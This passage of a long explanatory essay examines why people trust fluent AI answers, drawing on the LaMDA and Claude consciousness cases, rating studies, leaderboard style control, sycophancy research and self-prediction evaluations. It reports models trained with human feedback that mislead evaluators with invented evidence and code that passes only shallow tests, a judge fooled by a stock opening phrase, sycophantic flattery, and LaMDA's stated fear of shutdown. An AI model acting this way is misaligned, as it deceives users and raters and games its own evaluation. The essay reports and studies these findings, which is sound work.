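Most participants in the sunscreen research had a negative or undecided attitude towards chatbots, yet they rated ChatAI's trustworthiness at 5.11 out of 7, well above the midpoint of 4. In the first experiment, people who thought well of chatbots trusted ChatAI more. This attitude had a much larger effect on trust (*f* = 0.55) than the disclaimer did (*f* = 0.07).

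Part of the explanation is that judging AI in general is different from judging a particular reply. People asked about AI in general may think of lost jobs, surveillance or the companies that sell it, while people asked about a reply on sunscreen are reading text in which nothing looks wrong. Distrust is also often relative. A person can prefer a scientist to a chatbot and still prefer the chatbot to no advice, which is the choice they actually face late at night.

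Bayes' rule shows how someone who distrusts AI can still end up trusting a fluent answer. Suppose they think AI systems get only 40% of health questions right, which is odds of 2 to 3. They read a fluent reply and apply the four-to-one ratio from the earlier example of human speakers. This raises the odds to 8 to 3, so they are now 73% confident in the reply, though a model's fluency may not justify any increase.

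A campaign to make people more suspicious of AI would change only the general estimate they start from. If it lowered this person's estimate from 40% to 20%, their confidence in a fluent reply would fall from 73% to 50%, whether or not the reply was correct.

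## Do experts and professional raters see past the style?

Most participants in the experiments on trust were members of the public dealing with subjects outside their own field. People who build language models, check sources for a living or get paid to compare answers have more ways to catch a bad answer, but style affects them too. Their judgements also have wider effects, because developers use ratings to rank and train models.

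### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing whether LaMDA, the company's system for building chatbots, used discriminatory language. He was well placed to judge this, having studied cognitive and computer science and helped develop an algorithm for removing bias from machine learning (Tiku, 2022, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*). He started asking LaMDA about religion out of personal interest, and "one day it told me it had a soul", he said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2022).

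An exchange about Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics drew Lemoine in further. The law requires robots to protect themselves unless that conflicts with human orders or safety, and Lemoine thought it made them slaves. LaMDA's response was a question about how a butler differs from a slave. Lemoine answered that a butler gets paid, and LaMDA's reply was that it needed no money because it was an AI, which he took as self-awareness.

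In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google's executives a document setting out his case, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022). He pointed to LaMDA's interpretations of *Les Misérables* and a Zen koan, its descriptions of its feelings and its stated fear of being turned off. He was more careful than his reputation suggests. He conceded that nobody could yet answer the question definitively, and in the transcript he asked LaMDA whether he might be projecting. He also argued that science could not settle the matter because it has no accepted definition of sentience. *Is there anybody in there?* (Theos, 2022) considers this point important.

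The transcript is still weak evidence, because Lemoine's questions suggested the answers. Near the start, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. A program trained for conversation is likely to go along with such a premise. LaMDA also listed time with friends and family among its pleasures, and Lemoine himself noticed that it described things it had never done, such as being in a classroom. The published version combines several sessions, and Lemoine explained that he and his collaborator had edited some of their prompts but none of LaMDA's replies.

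When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said this was because she had treated it like a robot, so it told her what she wanted to hear. He may be right, but LaMDA could equally have been telling him what he wanted to hear.

Lemoine drew conclusions about ability and character from the same conversations. He told Tiku that LaMDA had good ideas about how to prove P = NP. When she asked for bold ideas on climate change, it suggested public transport, less meat, buying food in bulk and reusable bags. In a last message to 200 colleagues, he called LaMDA "a sweet kid who just wants to help the world". LaMDA had written a fable about a wise owl who protects the other animals and described the owl as itself, but this flattering self-description is not evidence of how it behaves.

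Google reviewed Lemoine's claims that LaMDA was sentient, rejected them and put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the two executives who dismissed the claims, had a similar impression of LaMDA. He wrote in the Economist that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent, but he did not conclude that it was sentient.

### Richard Dawkins and Claude

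The biologist Richard Dawkins came to regard the chatbot Claude as a friend. In *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry*, Dawkins (2026) gave arguments for thinking it conscious. He started from a version of the Turing test in which we should be more convinced that a machine is conscious if it passes longer and more searching questioning. Claude wrote him a sonnet on the Forth Bridge in seconds, a task that Turing's imagined witness had declined, and then wrote others in the styles of Keats, Kipling and William McGonagall.

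Dawkins also made an evolutionary argument. Natural selection presumably favoured consciousness because it lets animals do something they otherwise could not. He asked what consciousness is for if Claude is as competent as any evolved creature and is not conscious. He suggested that consciousness might be a useless by-product, that it might be needed to make pain impossible to ignore, or that there might be both a conscious and an unconscious way of being competent. If the last is right, Claude's competence doesn't show whether it is conscious, so the argument leaves the question open.

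A reply about time also impressed Dawkins. In it, Claude compared itself to a map, which contains space without travelling through it. The comparison is elegant but at best half right, because a language model processes the text it receives largely in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on those before. Dawkins asked whether a being that could produce such a thought could really be unconscious, but he did not check whether the thought was accurate.

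In a second essay, *When Claudia met Claudius*, Dawkins (2026) explained that he knew chatbots tended to flatter, so he had asked one new Claude whether Donald Trump was the worst American president and another whether he was the best. Both gave similar, noncommittal answers. He had also seen them make mistakes. ChatGPT had once told him that he had married a geneticist he had never met. Claude failed to work out what was wrong with his hearing aid, which a specialist fixed at once, and kept wishing him good night in the morning. He still found it extremely hard not to treat the two Claudes as genuine friends. When an automated reminder about the effects of long conversations appeared, he guessed in a footnote that it was "the mothership getting bossy", using "the mothership" to mean Claude's training.

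Gleick attributed Dawkins's view of Claude to the ELIZA effect. Claude had mentioned Thomas Nagel's paper on what it is like to be a bat, and Gleick remarked that the paper was no doubt in the training text. That explains the allusion without assuming an inner life, but it doesn't show that Claude has none. The ELIZA effect explains Dawkins's view only if he read too much into Claude's replies, and he and Gleick disagree about whether he did.

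In *Dawkins's leap of faith*, Hoskin reports a more precise objection from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, that Dawkins had confused intelligence with consciousness. A subtle reading of a novel is evidence of intelligence. Haggstrom, in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, reads Dawkins more generously, as extending to Claude what Turing called the "polite convention" that everyone thinks. The convention is easier to defend among people, who share a biology. Dawkins acknowledged to Hoskin that the machines have a different origin, and when asked in November 2026 if he still believed Claude was conscious, he said, "I don't know." He also asked what a future conscious model could do to convince people that Claude isn't already doing. His question suggests that conversation alone cannot settle whether a model is conscious.

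### What the two cases can show

Mishra (2026), in *Look What You Made Me Do*, concluded from the essays that if Dawkins could be charmed, "the gates were never going to hold for the rest of us". This assumes that Dawkins is harder to charm than most people, but his expertise is in evolution, not language models. Lemoine is a better example of someone whose relevant knowledge didn't protect him.

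Two cases are enough to show that education or technical knowledge does not make people immune. They cannot show how often such people are fooled, because newspapers do not profile engineers who use a chatbot and are not fooled. Popular Science's *This is what's going on with Google's AI* cites a New York Times report that hundreds of other Google researchers and engineers had used LaMDA and reached a different conclusion. Both cases also concern consciousness, where there is no established answer to check a judgment against, so mistakes are harder to identify than in an answer about tenancy law.

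### Researchers checking a model's answers

Better evidence comes from watching specialists work. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 11 PhD students and five postdoctoral researchers. Each spent half an hour thinking aloud while using a chatbot for a research task they had already planned, such as finding or summarising papers. They knew the study was about seeking information but not that it was about checking it.

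Nine of the 16 said they did not trust language models. All of them used what they already knew to judge accuracy, so errors that contradicted it stood out. They selectively checked summaries of papers they knew, but often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them, where they were less able to notice mistakes.

Style sometimes made participants more suspicious. One dismissed a wordy answer as "just words without any meaning" and went to Google instead, and two others looked for evidence when the chatbot made a bold claim. But another was reassured by references in proper academic format ("I like the look of that"). That format doesn't guarantee that the papers exist. A fifth participant asked for sources three times and got well-formatted references to papers that did not.

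Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe an "Illusion of Relevance", which arises when an answer opens by paraphrasing the question. One researcher wanted papers on storytelling in the design of health projects. The first answer mentioned storytelling in its opening paragraph, but none of the papers it listed seemed to be about it. He noticed only when the second answer also left it out, and then he reread his prompts to see whether the mistake was his.

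Checking could also make participants overconfident. One suspected that a quotation was invented, found its two halves in the source, and then accepted the next two quotations without checking them. Another rejected a paper because the tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

People who skip a check aren't always being gullible. One participant noticed that a summary named GPT-4 where the paper had used a variant called GPT-4V, but reasonably decided that the difference didn't matter to her. Several people said they would check later, before using anything in their own work, but the study could not track whether they did. It also did not count how many errors participants missed. Most used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current tools may produce fewer false references.

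### Evaluators who rewarded length

In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three members of the research team judged anonymised replies from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat. They scored answers to 10 questions about public events, then to seven everyday problems, and finally looked for errors in answers to six questions designed to mislead.

The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality. Asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat wrote 386. The extra words did not make Gemini's answer better, but the evaluators did not consistently object to its padding or its references. For a trip to Japan in mid-May, Le Chat recommended three cherry blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that the blossom is usually over by then. The evaluators rarely reported irrelevant material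 like this and seemed to think it added value.

The forms had separate ratings for correctness, depth and relevance, but the evaluators did not judge them separately. One answer lost marks for naming only one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics, although the question had asked for only one. A separate correctness rating adds little if raters base it on the same overall impression as their other ratings.

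Oliveira and colleagues conclude that reliance on surface cues grew as the tasks became denser. The study is too small to establish that, and the questions and forms changed in every round, which could explain any trend. Some of the missed errors are also debatable. None of the evaluators objected to a Gemini answer that correctly identified a UNESCO charter as nonexistent and then listed changes UNESCO had made in the same field. The analysts called the list misleading speculation, but a reader might have found it helpful.

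### Does AI literacy protect people?

If people are misled because they don't know how chatbots work, teaching them should help. olivia.science's *Critical AI* describes critical AI literacy as the knowledge someone needs for an expert-level critical perspective, such as being able to tell hype from real claims in computer science. 4TU.Ethics' *I know very well, but all the same…* objects that this addresses the wrong problem, because the problem is often what people want rather than what they know. It argues that people do need to know that a chatbot is a mechanism, but that knowing this does not protect them from harmful attachment.

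Some evidence suggests that knowing how language models work, or what a study is testing, doesn't reliably help people see past the style. Lemoine explained to LaMDA that it was a neural network with billions of weights, and in the same conversation promised to make sure that others treated it well. Oliveira's evaluators knew the purpose of their study and still missed errors. In Turing tests, interrogators who knew more about language models did not do consistently better.

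In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal after someone has measured them, but a carpenter who has measured them will cut both pieces of wood to the same length. Similarly, literacy may change what a person does about the impression of a knowledgeable friend without removing the impression.

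The kind of knowledge people have about chatbots probably matters more than the amount. Knowing that a chatbot only predicts text doesn't help people spot a wrong answer any more than a general warning does, but if they know that chatbots sometimes invent references, they know where to look for errors. Several of the researchers Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed had come across invented references before, and they made a point of looking up sources.

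The argument from desire fits companionship better than factual questions. A lonely person may not want to be reminded that the chatbot is a program, but a tenant asking about a rent increase wants the right answer and usually lacks the time or knowledge to check it. None of this evidence compares people who have had AI training with similar people who have not, so the size of any benefit from training is unknown.

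### How style enters the ratings

The same habits affect the scores developers use to compare models. Companies pay raters to choose the better of two answers, and public leaderboards collect similar ratings from volunteers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard, type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, without having to check anything first.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to write more or less assertively, then compared crowd workers' error reports with their own more careful checks. The crowd workers underestimated the rate of factual errors in assertive answers. *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) found that length affected votes in Chatbot Arena far more than headings, lists or bold type did.

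Their correction, called style control, adds a term for style to the formula that turns votes into rankings:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ(z_A − z_B))

Here β is a model's strength, z is its answer's score on a style feature, such as length, and γ is how much voters care about that feature. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, and is the same curve developers use to fit reward scores. The leaderboard estimates every β and γ together from all the votes, then ranks the models by β alone. In practice it uses several style features, each with its own score and γ.

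Suppose model A is stronger than model B by 0.2, and its longer, better formatted answers add another 0.3. Voters would choose A with probability σ(0.5), about 62%, compared with σ(0.2), about 55%, if style were equal. A leaderboard that doesn't correct for style would count the whole 0.5 as strength, making A's lead look two and a half times as large as it is. On the chess-style scale that Chatbot Arena uses, A would appear 87 points ahead instead of 35.

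The method can separate style from strength because each model's answers vary in style. Sometimes A writes less than B, and the votes in those cases show how much of A's usual lead depends on length. If every model always wrote in its own fixed style, no number of votes could separate the two.

The correction moved two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, down the ranking and moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B up. Chatbot Arena later made the corrected ranking its default.

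### What style control misses

The formula removes only the effects of features that someone has chosen to count. Headings are easy to count, but an assured tone, a friendly opening or a compliment on the question is harder to count. Any effect these have on voters stays in β unless the leaderboard adds a score for them.

It can also remove too much. A programming answer may be longer because it handles a case that the shorter one omits, and voters who prefer it are responding to substance. The single γ is also an average across questions, although people may want detail about a medical condition and one line about a train time.

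After the correction, β still measures what appeals to voters, who are no better informed than before. If two answers have the same length and format and one contains a false statement that nobody notices, the vote is no evidence of which is true.

Developers have an incentive to exploit this. In April 2025 Meta entered Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for conversation, which ranked second. The publicly released version later ranked about thirtieth.

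### When training rewards persuasion

Raters' mistakes affect leaderboard rankings, but training on ratings can also build those mistakes into a model. Training strengthens whatever earns approval, which includes both being right and making a wrong answer look right. On hard questions, the second may be the easier way to a higher score. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model planning to deceive.

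In an example with invented numbers, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Before training, raters approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Training makes the wrong answers more persuasive and changes nothing else, so raters now approve 70% of the wrong answers.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | All approved | Wrong, among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
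| Before training | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 70 | 23% |
| After training | 54 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 82 | 34% |

The approval rate has risen by 12 points, but the model is no more accurate, and an approved answer is now more likely to be wrong.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested smaller open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that their training examples covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style much more readily than its knowledge, and the crowd workers' ratings did not reveal this.

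In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's preferences. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. After the training, the models convinced evaluators more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task.

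The models' wrong answers had become harder to check. On the reading task, the models supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed the simple tests that evaluators were likely to try but failed more thorough ones. This is more serious than a preference for long answers, because the evaluators were looking for errors and had the material they needed to find them. However, they had little time, as paid raters often do, and the models are now old. Training doesn't need human raters when a program can check the answers, but open-ended advice still needs some kind of judge.

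### Models as judges

That judge is now often another language model, which is faster and cheaper than a person. Early versions were clearly biased toward longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) examined a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4, which by definition scores 50% against itself. Telling that version to be concise lowered its score to 22.9%, and telling it to be detailed raised it to 64.3%. A correction for length, similar in form to style control, narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

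Automated judges may be more biased than the people they stand in for. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to predict human preferences on pairs of answers in which one had more of a feature such as length, list formatting, jargon or vagueness. The models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs, and their choices differed from people's about 40% of the time. Such a model can pick up a slight tendency in its training data and apply it more strongly than the raters did. Training on extra pairs designed to counter the bias reduced it but did not remove it.

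Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that a model acting as a judge can be fooled even when it has the correct answer to compare against. Several judges, including some based on leading models of the time, could be induced to mark a response as correct when it contained only an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." In one training run, the judge kept rewarding such openers until the model being trained produced little else. Zhao and colleagues made a judge far more resistant by training it on the first sentences of solutions, labelled as wrong, but this kind of fix works only for tricks that someone has already discovered.

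## Why is considerate or principled talk taken as a sign of good character?

Listeners tend to think well of someone who explains why a cruel act is wrong and shows concern for the people it hurt. Such talk is weak evidence of goodwill in humans, and language models now write it on request. In several experiments, readers who did not know that a model had written such an explanation judged the author trustworthy and even virtuous.

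### A model against The Ethicist

Danica Dillion of the University of North Carolina and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They did not know who had written which advice, and they rated the model's as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

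In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Gary Marcus objects that online workers who read quickly may not appreciate an answer that Appiah thought about at length. This is a good reason not to treat their ratings as a measure of moral expertise, since these dilemmas have no answer key, but it doesn't affect the finding that people perceive such expertise.

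In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had 17 experts (academics and clergy), 69 business students and 100 people online rate advice from Appiah and GPT-4. They gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to copy so that a difference in style would not decide the result. When participants rated one piece of advice at a time, their usefulness ratings did not differ reliably between Appiah's and GPT-4's advice. When they chose between two pieces, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

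Knowing the source made some difference. In a second experiment with 642 people, 72.6% of those who saw only the dilemma said they would rather have a human expert's advice than an AI's. Among those who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were labelled and 46.3% did when they weren't. The first group was asked whom they would like to hear from, not which advice was more useful, so the drop from 72.6% to 53.2% is hard to interpret. The labels seem to have raised preference for the human's advice by about seven points.

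### The moral Turing test

An earlier experiment tested judgments of character more directly. The philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues had proposed a moral Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's talk about morality from a human's. A machine could fail by sounding more moral than people do, so they also proposed a comparative version, in which the judge says which of the two is more moral.

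Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions without live conversation. They asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why the act in each of ten short scenarios, such as a robbery at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. They paired the best student answer for each scenario with GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 US adults compared the pairs. They weren't told that a machine was involved, and only seven guessed that one was.

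A participant's score on each question is the number of pairs in which they favoured GPT-4 minus the number in which they favoured the student. "No preference" counts as zero.

| Which author or answer is more... | GPT-4's average lead, out of 10 pairs |
|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.96 |
| Rational | 2.40 |
| Trustworthy | 1.54 |
| Virtuous | 1.17 |
| Likely to come from a better person | 1.08 |
| Compassionate | −0.01 |

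GPT-4's leads on character were modest. A participant who chose GPT-4 as more trustworthy in five pairs and the student in three, with no preference in two, would score 2, above the average. GPT-4's lead on intelligence was about two and a half times its lead on virtue. Participants did not find GPT-4 more compassionate, which suggests that its advantage on virtue came from sounding principled rather than kind.

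Participants then learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair and tried to identify that answer. About 80% of them were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original version of the test after doing well in the comparative one. Participants also said they were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice, although they had just preferred GPT-4's moral reasoning.

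Students were an easy comparison for GPT-4, but professional columnists had not done better against ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) showed 404 people a reader's question with one reply from ChatGPT and one from a columnist. The participants found ChatGPT's reply more balanced, complete and empathetic.

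A single reply cannot show whether an adviser is consistent. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* reports that the chatbot's moral advice swayed people even though it was inconsistent.

### What in the wording earned the credit

In the robbery example, the student and GPT-4 both condemned the robber. The student wrote that he had hurt an innocent man to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Since the verdicts match, any difference in perceived virtue has to come from the reasons or their wording. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the ratings to style.

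The direct evidence on wording is weaker than that title suggests. When Aharoni and colleagues asked how the answers differed, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length (GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324). But participants said this after learning that a computer had written some of the answers, and they were explaining how the texts differed, not why one author had seemed more virtuous.

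In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 153 people answers that humans or two old GPT-3.5 models had written to moral and everyday dilemmas. An answer's length, typos and first-person pronouns predicted whether people thought a machine had written it, but did not themselves predict whether people agreed with it. People agreed less with answers that used words typical of weighing costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save".

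People also agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI, but it could partly be that people who dislike an answer are quicker to attribute it to a machine. Either way, a typo could affect how people judge a moral argument by changing their guess about who wrote it.

When Meincke and colleagues tried to match styles by having GPT-4 write like Appiah, it did no worse than he did, so its usual style cannot explain the whole result. Even so, Terwiesch told Scientific American that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from its delivery. A cleaner test would present the same verdict and reasons in both plain and polished prose, then ask readers which author is the better person.

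### Competence, warmth and empathy

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tested whether kindness helps a chatbot win trust. Their 115 participants had an average age of 21 and knew they were talking to a chatbot. Hidden instructions set two of the chatbot's traits to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For about half of the participants, the traits were competence and warmth, the two main dimensions on which people judge one another. For the rest, they were cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Each participant tried all nine combinations and rated each on seven-point scales.

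| Trait raised from minimal to maximal | Change in trust | Change in how human the chatbot seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | No significant effect |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No significant effect | +0.49 |

Competence had a standardised effect on trust (*d*) of 0.62 when raised from minimal to medium and 0.72 when raised from minimal to maximal. The same calculation gives a little under 0.2 for warmth. The warmth instructions changed how warm the chatbot seemed by 2.83 points, almost as much as the competence instructions changed how competent it seemed (2.97), so weak instructions don't explain warmth's smaller effect.

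Some warmth increased trust, but nearly all of the gain came from not being cold. Going from medium to maximal warmth added only about 0.06 points, so the simple claim that kindness increases trust is mostly wrong, at least for short conversations like these. Warmth had more effect on how human the chatbot seemed and how close people felt to it, which may matter more on a companion app than when someone asks a biology question.

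The result for affective empathy is less certain, because those instructions changed perceived affective empathy by only 0.9 points. But they did make the chatbot seem 1.3 points warmer, and trust still didn't change. Cognitive empathy may have worked differently. It also made the chatbot seem more competent, so people may have trusted it because it seemed to understand their problem.

Raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal also made it seem 0.86 points warmer, about twice the effect that raising its warmth had on how competent it seemed (0.40 points). A person who gets a useful answer may feel looked after, whatever its tone, which is one plausible reason why capable models get credit for good character.

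The participants had no answer key, however, so a chatbot that seemed capable but was wrong could have earned the same trust.

### Training models to be warmer

A kinder manner can also lead to less honest conduct. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer tone while keeping their meaning and facts. They then trained five models, from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

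The warm models gave wrong answers more often on every test. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract.

The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's illustration, a user says that they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one says it is sorry to hear how they feel and tells them they are right.

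Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often, so the training had not simply damaged them. Their answers were shorter, but a 7-point gap remained after adjusting for length. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, terse style did about as well as their originals or better. A developer who ran only the standard tests could have missed the problem.

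### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the comparison lacked a control because a cold rewrite also changes the tone. They added one by training models on conversations from the same source with the original replies. This alone lowered a small Llama model's score on school mathematics from 39% to 25%, whereas the version trained on warm replies scored 41%. A DeepSeek model fell from 82% to 55% with the original replies and to 59% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests.

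The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, which lose skills more easily in further training, and used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim did. Ibrahim's smallest model was the only one of that paper's models to lose general knowledge. The cold-style control used three larger models and remains good evidence that training on those conversations need not cause the errors.

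Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set that resembled the tests. One version used a warm tone throughout, while the other matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, firm where a user might want agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most of the damage disappeared with both versions, but the results stand out on one honesty test, which checks whether a model's statements under pressure contradict its stated beliefs.

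| Model | Honesty before training | Warm tone throughout | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

A consistently warm tone lowered honesty in all three models and did worse than the matched tone each time. The test has only 125 items, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, these results fit Ibrahim's conclusion better than the title of the paper that reports them. Neither paper shows how much warmth reduces honesty in the strongest current models, whose developers use more elaborate training.

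### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It is harder to spot on personal matters than on facts such as the shape of the Earth. Someone who describes a quarrel with a flatmate gives only one side of it, and a reply that takes that side sounds supportive.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic one rated its responses as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, possibly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view.

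The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) gives figures from a later version of this research, which covered 11 models and 2,405 participants. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. If people approved of 40 out of 100 actions, for example, the models would approve of about 60.

Agreeing with someone is different from being friendly to them, so this need not conflict with Kadambi's finding that warmth has little effect on trust. An AI can warmly tell a user that they were wrong. People who believe they were in the right may also take agreement as a sign of good judgement, in which case it raises trust by making the AI seem competent. The earlier experiment with AI teammates, in which people trusted supportive agents more than contrarian ones, fits this reading.

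Preference ratings can make the problem worse. The same review summarises earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that answers matching a user's stated view often get higher ratings, and that training on those ratings can make answers less truthful. Only the user rates the advice about the flatmate, and the user has no reason to mark it down.

### Can a model be both kind and accurate?

Tone is also part of good conduct. A doctor who delivers a correct diagnosis with contempt has treated the patient badly, and the patient may stop listening before the doctor explains the treatment. A model that ignored a user's distress would miss something relevant to what it should say. On this view, making a model colder would not fix sycophancy.

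Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm would reduce its accuracy. Their warm style included "validating language", which is already close to agreement, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from how they defined warmth. A model can validate a feeling without validating a belief. It can tell a sad user that it is sorry they feel low and that the Earth is round, and the sympathy does not make the correction harder to write. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together.

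The tone-matching experiment gives this idea some support, since matching tone avoided most of the loss of honesty seen in the uniformly warm models. But it also lowered Llama's score on a programming test from 43% to 32%, and the uniformly warm models scored higher on most measures of empathy.

Responding with concern can also make a model less helpful. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes pointed users to crisis services instead of answering. Tone-matched training did not eliminate sycophancy either, as the share of answers in which Llama resisted the user's view rose only from about 4% to about 10%.

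## Does what a model says about its values predict how it acts?

A kind or principled tone reveals very little about a model's character, but people can also ask the model about its values directly. A user can type "Would you ever mislead me?", and a developer can put thousands of such questions to a model before releasing it. The model's answers about what it values or would do are its stated values, and they help only if they match how it acts.

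Researchers in several 2026 studies compared what models say about their values with how they act, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what they counted as a statement or an action.

### Models predicting themselves

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) turned the question into a forecasting test in *Strangers to Themselves*. They used six small or mid-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running each leading model with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

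Each entry went through nine behavioural evaluations. Five tested whether a model favours some demographic groups in decisions such as loans, gives up a correct answer when the user objects, picks a wrong exam answer that is worth more points, lies under pressure, or misuses a forbidden tool. Two put the model in the role of an airline's customer service agent and recorded how often it broke company policy and transferred the customer to a human. Another used scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents. The ninth measured only knowledge, for comparison.

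The test of giving in to objections shows the procedure:

1. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects.
2. Whenever it answers correctly, a simulated user insists that a different option is right.
3. The measured rate for a subject is the share of correct answers that the model then abandons.
4. Separately, the researchers ask the model how often it would give in on that subject.
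5. They compare the predictions with the measured rates on 23 subjects that they had set aside for the final scoring.

### Correlation and the noise ceiling

The comparison uses the Pearson correlation, which shows how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) ÷ √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

Here *p* is the predicted rate for a subject, *m* is the measured rate, and a bar marks an average over all subjects. A score of 1 means that the predictions follow the measured rates perfectly, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means that they run exactly the wrong way. In this invented example, three models with the same behaviour make different predictions:

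| Subject | Measured rate | Model A predicts | Model B predicts | Model C predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 10% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Law | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Physics | 30% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Ethics | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Correlation | | 1 | 0.6 | none (scored as 0) |

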